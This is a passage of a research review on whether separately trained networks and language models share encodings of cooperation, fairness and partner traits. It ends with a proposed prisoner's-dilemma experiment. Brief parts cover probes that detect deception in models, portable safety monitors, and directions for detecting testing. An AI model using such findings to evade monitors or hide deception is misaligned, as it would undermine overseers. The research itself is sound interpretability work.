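To follow tit for tat, an agent has to separate histories that end in C from those that end in D. To follow the more forgiving rule, it only has to separate DD from the rest. An agent that must be able to follow both has to keep CD and DD apart from each other and from the other two histories, but it can merge CC with DC. Two agents with different pairs of rules could therefore end up with the same groupings, just as Park's models agreed without a common task.

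This argument is about which histories an agent must tell apart, so it doesn't explain why distances between cities, which CKA measures, also became more alike.

When Huang and colleagues added channels to a task, lengthened the delay or required a second output, networks' dynamics became more alike across seeds, but their weights moved further apart. The similarity of the networks' representations, measured with SVCCA, did not follow the same pattern. SVCCA drops low-variance directions and then applies CCA.

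The difference may come from how each study added tasks. Park's tasks all used the same coordinates, so each new task put further demands on one shared encoding. Most of the harder tasks in the other study added independent channels, each with its own signal to remember. If this explanation is right, playing several games with one partner should make agents' encodings of that partner more alike, but adding partners to the same game might not.

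Park also found that a model does not automatically add new items to a shared encoding. A model trained on all seven tasks was taught 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. It could use them fairly well in the other tasks if it learned them through questions about angles, but only for distance if it learned them through questions about distance. An agent with a well-organised encoding of familiar partners might similarly fail to add a newcomer whom it has met in only one game.

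### Learning method

A *value-based* method trains a network to estimate how much future reward each action will bring, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. A *policy-gradient* method adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly. Both can lead to the same behaviour, but Halvagal, Lee and Chung found that the two methods organise a network's internal states differently (*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, 2026).

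Two networks learned to find a goal in a maze with six successive left-or-right choices. One learned by a value-based method called DQN, the other by a policy-gradient method called PPO. The networks saw the same images and had the same architecture up to their output layers. PPO also trains a value estimate, but mainly to make its policy updates less noisy.

Halvagal and colleagues then asked which positions in the maze each network treated as alike. One possibility is to group positions that call for the same action. Another is to group positions that are equivalent by a symmetry of the task. A symmetry pairs each position *s* with a position *s*′ and each action *a* with an action *a*′, so that

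P(next position *t* | *s*, *a*) = P(next position *t*′ | *s*′, *a*′) and reward(*s*, *a*) = reward(*s*′, *a*′).

In a two-by-two grid with the goal at the top right, the top-left and bottom-right squares are equivalent in this sense. Each is one step from the goal, and swapping "right" with "up" and "left" with "down" turns one into the other. But the agent has to move right from the top-left square and up from the bottom-right one.

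For each kind of grouping, the researchers averaged the similarity between the internal states of all grouped pairs and compared it with the average over all pairs of positions:

| | Positions with the same best action | Positions equivalent by symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Value-based (DQN) | Little more alike than average | Much more alike than average |
| Policy-gradient (PPO) | Much more alike than average | Little more alike than average |

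Of all pairs of positions, 30% share a best action and 2.4% are equivalent by symmetry. Of the symmetric pairs, 62% also share a best action, which accounts for the slight similarity DQN shows for same-action pairs. But only 5% of same-action pairs are symmetric, so symmetry can't explain PPO's result.

DQN also learns from a store of past experience, whereas PPO is *on-policy*, meaning it learns only from what its current policy does. To separate this difference from the learning objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third network with Deep SARSA, which is on-policy like PPO but value-based like DQN. They trained it in a smaller maze with random starting positions and extra rewards for progress, and retrained DQN and PPO there for comparison. The SARSA network grouped positions by symmetry, as DQN did. This suggests that the difference between the DQN and PPO representations comes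 from learning values rather than from the source of the experience.

The pattern partly carried over to two other games. In the pole-balancing game, DQN and PPO both produced similar states for situations with the same action, but only DQN also did so for mirror-image situations. In Pong, DQN's states were slightly more similar than average for mirror-image situations, while PPO's were slightly more similar than average for situations with the same action, though mainly in its last layers.

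The main comparison has only one network per method, so it gives little evidence of how much networks trained by the same method differ between seeds. The smaller maze and the other games partly make up for this, because a fluke of one seed would be unlikely to recur in all of them.

### Grouping partners instead of positions

For agents with partners, one method may group partners by how much the agent can expect to earn from them, and the other by the reply they call for. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, these can give opposite answers in a long game:

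| Partner | Best reply | Agent's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Plays tit for tat | Cooperate | 3 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | Defect | 3 |
| Always cooperates | Defect | 5 |

The first two partners belong together when grouped by expected return, and the last two when grouped by best reply. Neither grouping matches how often the partners contribute, because the random partner contributes half as often as the one that always cooperates, and the tit-for-tat partner contributes as often as the agent does.

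This example could also show whether value-based networks group by value or by symmetry. Halvagal and colleagues note that the two groupings coincide in the maze, so the maze leaves this unclear. The tit-for-tat partner and the random partner are worth the same to the agent, but relabelling actions can't turn one into the other, because only the tit-for-tat partner responds to what the agent does. If a value-based agent represented these two partners alike, it would be grouping them by value.

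Applying the method to such agents will take some work, because it assumes that a network's current input determines its state. Halvagal and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when the agent can't observe everything or has a recurrent network. An agent that has to infer its partner's character from past moves will usually meet both conditions. Even if a policy-gradient agent groups partners by reply, a probe may still recover their past contributions from its internal state.

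Changing the training objective can leave some of what a network encodes unchanged. Shi and colleagues study contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell matching pairs of items from mismatched ones. They prove that, in a simplified model with enough data, two learners with different contrastive objectives place the same items closer together and the same items further apart, but at different distances. Some of their results on real trained networks, which fall outside the theorem's assumptions, contradict their predictions.

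The learning method can also change the encoding indirectly, by changing which policy a run reaches. Imagine that each policy has its own encoding, so that two runs match only if they learn the same policy. Suppose value-based runs learn to cooperate 80% of the time and policy-gradient runs 30% of the time, and all the others learn to defect. Two value-based runs then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and two policy-gradient runs with probability 0.58. But one run of each kind matches with probability only

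0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38.

The methods would seem to produce different encodings, even though every run that reached a given policy encoded its partner the same way. To find the direct effect of the method, researchers would have to compare runs that learned the same policy.

### Architecture

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three tasks, including flip-flop and integration. They used four architectures, two activation functions (the rules that turn a unit's total input into its activation), three sizes and four strengths of penalty on large weights, with 30 seeds for each combination.

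Both SVCCA and CKA sorted the networks by architecture and activation function. The researchers then looked for each network's fixed points, the states in which it stays if its input does not change. In the flip-flop task, a typical network had a stable fixed point for each of its eight possible memories, and unstable ones that routed it between memories. This map of states and routes was very similar across all architectures. The comparison required networks to have the same number of fixed points, so the researchers discarded those that differed, which made up less than 10% of the total.

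Integration gave similar results. All the architectures added up their inputs in essentially the same way, but the simplest stored the total along one direction and the more complicated ones spread it over many. Toy agents A and C differ in the same way.

In some cases, architecture affected the similarity score more than learning did. On the integration task, a trained network could be more similar to an untrained network than to a trained network with a different activation function. A low score between two agents with different architectures would therefore be weak evidence that they had learned different things about a partner.

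Larger networks were also more alike across seeds in their dynamics, weights and behaviour when Huang and colleagues held constant how much training reshaped the networks' features. The three-channel flip-flop task was an exception under standard training, with wider networks showing more varied dynamics. Comparing small agents with large ones therefore risks confusing the effect of size with the effect of a change in how features develop.

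### Networks that predict what happens next

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, studied *world models*, networks that predict how an environment will change after an action. In each model, a pretrained, frozen vision encoder turned images into features, and a six-layer transformer, the predictor, learned to predict the next features. The researchers changed the encoder but kept the predictor's design the same, so the study tests whether predictors that receive different features from the same world come to represent it alike. It does not test whether predictors with different designs do.

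All but one of the encoders were vision transformers, trained with DINOv2, SigLIP or MAE. The other was a ResNet, an older convolutional design. Li, Ma and colleagues measured neighbour overlap between each predictor and one fixed reference, a predictor trained on the smallest DINOv2 encoder, in five simulated environments, including mazes and a rope. They chose this reference because it planned well.

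During ten rounds of training, the SigLIP and MAE predictors became more similar to the reference in most environments, while the ResNet predictor stayed far from it. Longer training kept this broad order but did not steadily increase the similarity.

The encoders were already somewhat alike, so the predictors might have inherited their similarity from them. To check, the researchers compared the encoders' features directly. Overlap was usually lower among the predictors after one round of training than among the encoders, but often rose again by the tenth round. Over the same period, the predictors did not generally become more like their own encoders, so their later similarity seems to come from learning to predict.

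Li, Ma and colleagues attribute the ResNet gap to architecture, but weak learning could account for at least some of it. The ResNet model was a much worse planner than the others in several environments. In Wall, for example, it reached the goal 30% of the time, against 90% for the reference model.

The researchers also tested whether one predictor could use another's states. They joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another and trained only small adapter networks to connect them. The table gives the share of planning attempts that succeeded in two of the environments:

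| First three layers | Last three layers | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

In PointMaze, every combination worked fairly well. In Wall, the success rate was close to zero when MAE supplied the early layers, although the complete MAE model succeeded more than half the time. Li, Ma and colleagues suggest that MAE's early layers lack information that the other model's later layers need. Translation between toy agents A and C also works in only one direction, because A's count loses the order of the moves. However, the adapters are nonlinear and trained, so they may supply some of the structure themselves. Joining a trained predictor to an untrained one would show how much they supply.

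### Inferences for social variables

Applied to agents with partners, this evidence suggests the following predictions, all of which are inferences from non-social networks:

| What changes | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Seed | Among runs that learn the same policy, a linear map will translate most of what they store about a partner, but they may update it differently. |
| Tasks | Agents will agree more if they learn several games that all depend on the same trait of a partner. |
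| Learning method | Value-based agents will group partners by expected return, and policy-gradient agents by best reply. |
| Architecture | RSA and CKA scores will fall more than the accuracy of translation between agents. |

The evidence doesn't show which factor matters most, because no study varied all four and measured them on one scale.

Probe results for partner welfare need particularly careful interpretation in value-based agents. These agents have to estimate their own future payoffs, which equal their partner's when the two players always match each other's moves. A probe for the partner's expected payoff would then succeed on any agent that had learned to predict its own payoff. Agents trained from ten different seeds might agree perfectly on this variable even if none of them represented the partner's welfare.

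## Do language models share an encoding of cooperation and of moral concepts?

Language models from different companies are only weakly independent of each other. They differ in seed, size, training method and, to some extent, architecture, but they all learn from human writing, much of it the same. Even if they encoded fairness or cooperation alike, that might not be the broad agreement that a natural abstraction requires.

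### The trouble with shared text

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection taken largely from the public internet. This stage, called pretraining, produces a *base* model. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of a common source than shared correct answers, since two models may agree on a correct answer because it is true. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, independent random errors would match a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, though, so shared training text may not explain all of this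 agreement.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, and suggests overlapping training data as the first explanation. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half the questions resolve "yes" and two forecasters choose probabilities independently and at random, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, their errors will still correlate at 0.8.

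Evidence from open-ended answers has a similar problem. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to the request "Write a metaphor about time". The answers fell into two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. A reply, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), disputes this example and argues that the original comparison was too easy. The original paper compared answers to the same prompt with pairs that had no topic or vocabulary in common, and almost any two answers to one prompt would look alike by that standard.

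*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) provides the most specific example. It finds that models from four families make similar errors about the world's writing systems, and attributes these errors to the web text that all four learned from. If models can pick up the same misconceptions from shared text, they can also pick up the same way of talking about fairness.

### Moral foundations in 14 models

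In psychology, Moral Foundations Theory sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and some versions add liberty. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the first five in seven base models from four families and in the instruction-tuned version of each.

The researchers used about 200 short scenarios for each foundation and about 200 more that broke ordinary social norms, such as rules of etiquette. Some scenarios came from an existing psychological test, and a language model wrote the rest, which people then checked. To get one direction per foundation in every layer, the researchers averaged a model's internal states over the matching scenarios and subtracted the average over contrasting ones.

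To compare these directions with human judgments, the researchers gave the models Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation, without showing the labels, and measured how far the model's internal state for each post lay along each direction. All 35 combinations of base model and foundation showed a significant separation, of between 0.16 and 0.71 standard deviations at the layer where it was largest. Even at 0.71, the two groups overlap a great deal, so the directions agree with human labels on average but would misclassify many individual posts.

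Yu and colleagues also steered the models by adding a multiple of a direction to their internal states while they answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added, and subtracting the direction shifted them the other way. Steering also changed answers to questionnaires about general values and political ideology. This is good evidence that the directions can influence what the models say about morality.

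Instruction tuning strengthened the separation for the moral foundation of care in one Llama model and for sanctity in Mistral, but weakened it for all five foundations in the smallest Qwen2.5 model. The features most aligned with the moral directions peaked in the middle layers of the Llama models, but in the final layers of the larger Qwen model.

Yu and colleagues built each direction in the model they tested it on, and in their main experiments they did not transfer directions or probes between models. They showed that all 14 models encode the moral foundations and that steering along those directions works, but they did not show that any two models encode the foundations in the same way.

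These 14 successes are not independent, because each instruction-tuned model descends from a base model in the same sample. All seven pretraining runs learned the foundations, which puts the lower 95% bound on the share of similar runs that would do so at 65%. But as a sample of possible bodies of text, the seven runs are close to a single case, for which the bound is 5%.

### Comparing the layout of moral directions

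Researchers can compare models by the angles between directions within each model, because a direction in one model has no fixed counterpart in another. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six probes, one for each moral foundation, including liberty, on two small models with different architectures. One was an ordinary transformer, and the other was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many subnetworks.

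The measure was the cosine of the angle between two probes' directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Its average over all pairs of foundations ranged from 0.22 to 0.27 across the layers of the first model and from 0.22 to 0.29 across those of the second. In the ordinary transformer, six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, averaged 0.01. The average for the moral directions rose from 0.06 before training to about 0.3 within the first few thousand steps, so the similarity came from learning. The moral directions may share emotional charge rather than morality, a possibility Reblitz-Richardson leaves open.

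Even with equal averages, the two models could place different pairs of foundations close together. They partly agree on the pairs, since care and sanctity formed the most stable pairing in both. The theory instead predicts one group of care, fairness and liberty and another of loyalty, authority and sanctity. Neither model showed this split, but with only six foundations, no result could have been statistically significant.

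Reblitz-Richardson attributes the shared layout to the training text rather than the architecture. Both models came from the same laboratory and learned from comparable text, so the experiment varied the architecture while keeping the most likely cause of agreement nearly constant.

### A response to the word "Cooperate"

The prisoner's dilemma tests cooperation more directly. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four models play 50 rounds with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. When asked only for a move, the three larger models cooperated in every round against copies of themselves, while the smallest, Llama-3-8B, almost always defected.

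The researchers then applied each model's output step to its intermediate layers, which shows the move it would favour if processing stopped there. They did this for three models from two developers, and the probability of cooperating surged late in all three:

| Model | Peak probability of cooperating | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.97 | 0.59 |

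This looks like a common way of processing a social dilemma, but it depends on the words used to describe the dilemma. When the researchers renamed the moves "Circle" and "Square" and left the payoffs alone, the late surge disappeared in Llama-3-8B, the model they examined for this. The three larger models, which had always cooperated, then cooperated 36% to 52% of the time. In six randomly generated dilemmas with neutral labels, they cooperated in at most 39% of rounds.

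The surge also does not reliably predict how the models play. Llama-3-70B has the highest final probability of the three models, but by the paper's own measure it defected almost every time when it reasoned step by step first. This contradicts Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's statement that the final probabilities rank the models by how much they cooperate in that mode.

A probe on Llama-3-8B identified which history of play a prompt contained with perfect accuracy in every layer. But in these prompts the partner had made the same move in every round, so any single past move was enough to identify the history. A probe on an untrained network might do as well. The result shows that the model's internal state contains the partner's moves, as the prompt does, but not that the model keeps a summary of histories in which the partner's moves vary.

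Lekeas and Stamatopoulos could also control Llama-3-8B's choice through a single direction in its internal state. Fixing the state's position along that direction moved the probability of cooperating from 0 to 0.925. They then derived the direction again from three new sets of prompts. The new directions nearly matched each other but were almost perpendicular to the original, and fixing the state along a new one had little effect. Noël found the same sensitivity to prompts in directions meant to detect testing. A difference between two models' "cooperation" directions would therefore mean little unless both were derived from identical prompts.

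### Do similar models cooperate because they see partners alike?

Potter and colleagues found that language models with more similar representations cooperate better. They measured similarity with linear CKA, averaged over all pairs of layers, and related it to results in four games that involve cooperation or coordination. They controlled for whether the two models were identical, belonged to the same family, used the same tokenizer or differed in size.

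Similarity still predicted better results, with a coefficient of 0.060 (p = .001). Similarity was rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and results were expressed in standard deviations, so the most similar pairs did 0.06 standard deviations better than the least similar. This effect is small, but it was larger than that of any of the four controls. In four joint writing tasks, more similar pairs produced fewer distinct responses (−0.087, p = .026), with no clear change in quality.

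The texts used for CKA contained no partner, so these results don't measure how a model encodes its partner. The link between similarity and cooperation was strongest for the first third of the layers, so Potter and colleagues suggest that a shared understanding of words and their meanings matters most. That would help directly in the word-guessing game, where one model has to interpret the other's hint. It could also help in the public goods game, because each player sees the other's written reasoning after every round. Potter and colleagues add that nobody can directly measure how much two models' training data overlap, and that similarity may partly reflect such hidden factors. Shared training text could therefore explain both the similarity and the cooperation.

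The lowest similarity score in the study, 0.106, is between two sizes of the same model, Gemma 3. It seems unlikely that these two have less in common than any other pair. CKA can be misleading when a few activations are extremely large, which may have happened here.

### Moving internal states between models

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) tested whether one model can use another's internal states. The study trained a small network to translate states from the middle of one model into states from the middle of another. It then checked, for each of 20 new questions, whether the translated state was closest to the second model's own state for the same question.

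| From | To | Correct matches (chance: 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | Phi-3-mini | 45% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Mistral-7B | 50% |
| Phi-3-mini | Mistral-7B | 45% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | FLAN-T5 | 5% |

The first three pairs consist of decoder-only models, which process each word using only the words before it. FLAN-T5's encoder also uses the words that follow.

Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted translated states into the second model as it began to write, and checked whether the resulting text resembled the original question more than it resembled the other 19 questions. This worked in 7 of 30 trials (23.3%) from Qwen2 to Phi-3, and in none when the inserted state came from a different question (p = 0.047). It never worked with Mistral as the receiver. Even in successful trials, the text was only loosely related to the question. For example, "What is the square of 9?" led to text about the area of a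 triangle.

Success therefore depended on the receiving model, but architecture only partly explains the difference. FLAN-T5 was the only model of its type, and Mistral failed to use the inserted states even though it is decoder-only, like Phi-3. Cárdenas Piepereit mentions size, instruction tuning and the choice of layer as other possible causes.

The study also tested what kind of similarity the models capture, using 12 pairs of associated words and 12 pairs of synonyms. Associated words had unusually similar internal states at every tested layer in Qwen2 and Mistral. Synonyms did so only in Mistral. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that, for most of these models, the agreement reflects which words occur together in text more than what they mean. However, this test examined each model separately and did not measure what translation preserved. Mistral, the only model that grouped synonyms reliably,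 was also the one that could not use inserted states.

### Moving probes and steering directions

Probe transfer often shows only that a variable is decodable from both models, because the map fitted between them supplies the alignment. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid fitting a map. They give every model the same few hundred anchor texts and describe each new text by the angles between its internal state and those of the anchors. Each number in the description refers to the same anchor in every model, so a probe trained on one model can run unchanged on another. The probe will work only if the property it detects is related to the anchors in much the same way in both models.

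Their scores give the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 50 is no better than guessing:

| What the probe detects | Trained on the same model | Moved from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content (BeaverTails prompts) | 94.9 | 86.4 |
| Unsafe content (Toxic-chat prompts) | 87.5 | 83.6 |
| Correct option (TruthfulQA, two options) | 89.1 | 73.1 |
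| Whether a maths solution will be right, in GPT-OSS-20B | 78.5 | 52.4 |

The first two rows are the best evidence that separately trained models encode something close to harm in compatible ways. They average over six models from three developers. Ordinary probes moved between two of these models performed at chance, even though the models' internal states had the same dimensions. But unsafe text often has a distinctive topic and vocabulary, so the probes may have relied on those rather than on a concept of harm. The labels came from another language model.

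In the last row, the probe from other models does no better than chance at predicting whether GPT-OSS's solution will be right. GPT-OSS does encode this information, since a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself scores 78.5.

Results for honesty are mixed. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) used the same kind of anchors to move a lie-detecting probe between three small models from different families. The probe scored 93.3 on average, and 82.1 when the way of prompting the lie also changed. However, the prompts for lies were longer than those for honest answers. After Nyoma added filler to equalise the lengths, transfer between two of the models still scored 87 to 90. Transfer to and from the third, Phi-3, fell sharply or reversed. In one case the score dropped from 96 to nearly 0, meaning that the probe consistently ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The filler affected Phi-3 unusually strongly,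 so the drop or reversal may be an artefact of the control. In a separate test on one of the models, adding the deception direction never produced a coherent lie.

Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, found less evidence that unrelated models share an encoding of truthfulness. They scored each attention head, a small component that moves information between words, by how well a probe on its output could distinguish truthful answers from made-up ones. The scores correlated at 0.51 to 0.64 between a base model and versions of it adapted to handle images, even when the test data differed, but at only 0.04 to 0.08 between two unrelated models.

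This comparison paired heads by position, though, and similar heads need not be in the same position in separately trained models. Rotating one model's probe weights to match the other's raised the correlation in a related test from 0.10 to 0.31. That suggests some common structure, but much less than within a family. The agreement within a family is inherited rather than convergent, because adapting a model to images barely changes its attention weights.

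Transfer between different sizes of a model is also weak evidence of convergence, because models released together by one developer probably share even more of their training than models from different companies. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) took directions that change the language of a reply and used a linear map to transfer them from a small Gemma 2 model to a larger one. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with directions from smaller ones.

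No known study has moved a probe for fairness, or for a partner's cooperativeness, from one language model to another.

### Is the shared text a flaw or evidence?

A sceptic can argue that models trained on the same text should be expected to agree. If people write about fairness in regular ways, any good predictor of text will learn those regularities, whether they come from the structure of social life or from the habits of a few influential traditions. Testing another model trained on the same text would then add little evidence about where the regularities come from.

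A defender of naturalness can reply that people are learners too, and that the text records the concepts they found useful. People have a word for trees because there are trees, and perhaps they have a word for cheating because anyone who cooperates needs to notice cheats. Yu and colleagues describe language as a primary medium of moral transmission, and cite work by Li and Tomasello on how people use it to establish, revise and coordinate norms. If the defender is right, we can use language models to study what human learners have converged on.

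Both arguments have merit, but they support different claims. Human text is good evidence for what Wentworth calls human-compatibility because it shows which concepts people use. It is much weaker evidence that a wide variety of minds would form the same concepts, because human writers share social instincts and their societies have borrowed ideas from each other for thousands of years. A model trained on their writing also has no sure way to separate the concepts any cooperating group would need from those that happened to become popular. Models seem to learn misconceptions about writing systems along with the facts.

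The two readings make different predictions when the description of a situation changes but its structure does not. A model that had learned the structure should treat a prisoner's dilemma the same way whatever its moves are called. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiment, the models did not, which supports the sceptic about cooperation. Moral foundations are harder to test this way, because the scenarios and posts that define them are themselves written in moral language.

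### Learning without anyone's words

An agent that learns only by playing a game has never read about fairness, generosity or betrayal. If many such agents encoded a partner's contributions in a similar way, the encoding could not have come from human writing. It would have to come from the game, the partners or the training method. Researchers can change any of these and retrain the agents, but they cannot rerun human history with different payoffs to see whether people would still write about fairness.

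People still influence these agents by choosing the games and the rewards. If the agents failed to form a moral concept, that would not show that the concept is unnatural, because some concepts may be useful only to agents that can make promises, complain and gossip.

A language model could still learn about fairness from training text with the moral words removed. Stories about harvests, debts and shared meals describe who gave, who took and what happened next, even if they never use the word "fair".

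## What experiment would test the convergence of social encodings directly?

A direct test would train many agents separately on the same social dilemma, show them all the same recorded games, and compare how their internal states encode the partner. Researchers who train agents together seldom examine their internal states. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call interpretability "anecdotal" in their field. Nobody has run the design proposed below, and other researchers could reasonably choose different partners or networks.

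### Sixty agents, three environments

The agents have one of three architectures: a recurrent network, a transformer, or a feedforward network that receives the last 20 rounds at once. They learn by a value-based or a policy-gradient method, since these two methods grouped maze positions differently. With ten seeds for each combination, there are 60 agents and 1,770 pairs:

| What the two agents share | Pairs |
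|---|---|
| Architecture and learning method (one recipe) | 270 |
| Architecture only | 300 |
| Learning method only | 600 |
| Neither | 600 |

The agents never read text and never meet each other. They play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for a random number of rounds, against scripted partners of three kinds:

| Partner | Best reply in a long game | Agent's payoff per round |
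|---|---|---|
| Plays tit for tat | Always cooperate | 3 |
| Returns cooperation and forgives 70% of defections | Always defect | 3.8 |
| Cooperates while its own score averages at least 2 per round | Defect every third round | 3.67 |

An agent has to use its partner's past responses to tell these kinds apart. Against the third kind, it also does better if it tracks the partner's score. Each player occasionally gains or loses 3 points at random, and both players see it, so defecting on a fixed schedule is not enough. Defecting against a cooperating partner lowers that partner's score by 3 points, so a random gain by the partner lets the agent defect once more before the partner retaliates.

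The second environment is the same game on a small grid. In each round, each player walks to one of two tiles, and their choices determine the payoffs. The agents see positions and colours instead of coded moves, but researchers can present any history of play in either form.

In the control environment, the partner chooses each move by coin flip, and a light shows which move will earn the agent a bonus of 3 points. Choosing the other move can never gain more than 2 points, so following the light is always best. The partner's record doesn't help the agent choose a move or predict reward, but the agent still uses both moves. The light also appears in the other two environments, where it carries no information.

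Training 60 agents in each environment takes 180 runs. Wolski and colleagues needed up to nine hours per run for the card game Yokai. At nine hours per run, the whole experiment would take 1,620 hours on one graphics processor, but this game should take much less time.

The experiment should test two values of the entropy bonus, a term that policy-gradient methods often include to reward an agent for keeping its choices random. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs*, raised this bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 in two-player Hanabi. Self-play barely changed, from 24.51 to 24.48, but cross-play rose from 15.45 to 24.45. If seeds agree at only one value of the bonus, their agreement would be stronger evidence about the training method than about partners.

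### Separating contribution, welfare and reward

In ordinary play, the partner's contributions, its score and the agent's own score rise and fall together. Researchers can pull them apart by choosing the histories they show the agents. Here are three games of four rounds, with the agent's move first:

| Round | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, D | C, C |
| 2 | C, C | C, D | D, C |
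| 3 | C, C | D, C | D, D |
| 4 | D, D | D, C | D, D |
| **Partner's cooperations** | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **Partner's points** | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| **Agent's points** | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Games 1 and 2 give both players the same scores, but the partner's contributions differ. In game 3, the partner contributes the same as in game 2 but gets a different score. The agent's score is the same in all three games, so an agent that stored only its own reward would treat them alike. Adding the same few rounds to the end of each game would stop a probe from relying on the last move.

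The agent cooperated three times in game 1, twice in game 2 and once in game 3, so a probe could be detecting the agent's own conduct. Choosing different moves can't fix this between games 1 and 2, because the gap between the players' scores is always five times the gap between how many times they cooperated. If both scores stay fixed, the two players' cooperations must change by the same number. The lucky gains and losses change a score without changing any move, so researchers can use them to assemble histories in which both players' cooperations and both scores are uncorrelated.

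The agent's expected future reward is harder to separate from the partner's record, because the record helps to predict it. Researchers could compare histories that differ in the record but give the agent the same value estimate. The policy-gradient agents should have separate networks for the policy and the value estimate. Otherwise, training to predict reward would shape the same internal states that determine the agent's moves.

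### Sorting agents by policy

Some runs will probably learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat partners and others to defect against everyone. Before examining the agents' internal representations, researchers should sort the agents by how they play against a fixed set of partners. If six of the ten agents trained with one recipe cooperate and four defect, 21 of the 45 pairs share a policy and 24 do not. Averaging over all 45 pairs would mix differences in encoding with differences in what the agents learned to do.

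Researchers should still report the comparison across policies, because if cooperators and defectors encode the partner's record alike, the encoding doesn't depend on whether the agent cooperates. They should also report how many runs learned each policy, and set any minimum score for including a run in advance so that they can't drop the defectors afterwards.

### Reading and translating the states

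To start the analysis, researchers replay several thousand histories to every agent and record its internal state after each one. They then train linear probes on each agent for the partner's cooperation rate, average score and type. They include type because, in theory, agents have more reason to share an encoding of a partner's lasting type than of its running total.

The probes are trained on some partners and tested on others, including kinds that no agent met in training, such as partners that forgive 40% of defections. A probe's score counts as evidence of learning only if it is higher than the same probe's score on untrained agents and on agents from the control environment. The control agents are the stricter comparison, because they have learned to process the same inputs without needing the partner's record.

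Next, researchers fit a map from one agent's states to another's without using partner labels. They first reduce both sets of states to the same number of main directions, and they allow the map only to rotate the states and rescale them all by the same factor. For a strict test that shows more than decodability, they fit the map only on histories in which every partner cooperated equally often, then test it on partners who cooperated at different rates.

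Such histories leave part of the map undetermined. Researchers should fill in that part at random many times and average the scores. *Prism* (2026) shows why one random choice isn't enough. It transferred a policy from one game-playing agent to another by matching 64 "concepts" from each. With random matchings, the agent won 48.4% of games on average, but win rates for single matchings ranged from 0% to 96%. Another method matched all 64 concepts to the same one, which made the agent play one fixed action whatever was on the board, and it still won 97.2% of games. A high win rate therefore didn't mean that anything useful had transferred.

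Testing on unfamiliar partners also guards against mistaking a match created by the map for a similarity between the agents. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), researchers used very flexible maps to look for a known algorithm inside a language model. When the test used names absent from the fitting data, they could no longer align an untrained model with the algorithm, but they could still align a trained one.

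For targeted RSA and CKA, researchers would divide the partner's cooperation rate and score each into low, middle and high, then average each agent's states within each of the nine combinations. The layout of these averages would show, for example, whether an agent's activity varies much more with the partner's cooperation rate than with the partner's score.

They can also vary how strictly distances must match. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, give two models credit for each neighbour they share, multiplied by

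exp(−|log *d* − log *d*′| / *τ*),

where *d* and *d*′ are the two models' distances to that neighbour, after rescaling. If the distances differ by 10%, the models keep 91% of the credit at *τ* = 1 and almost none at *τ* = 0.01. In vision and language models, agreement weakened as *τ* shrank. Reporting agents' scores at several values would show where between "same neighbours" and "same distances" their agreement stops.

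Researchers should ideally choose the layers before seeing any scores. If they search for the best match, they should correct the final score, shuffling the partners in the same way for every layer. When Gröger and colleagues corrected each pair of layers separately, the best score for unrelated artificial networks still rose with the number of layers.

### Trying the measures on known cases

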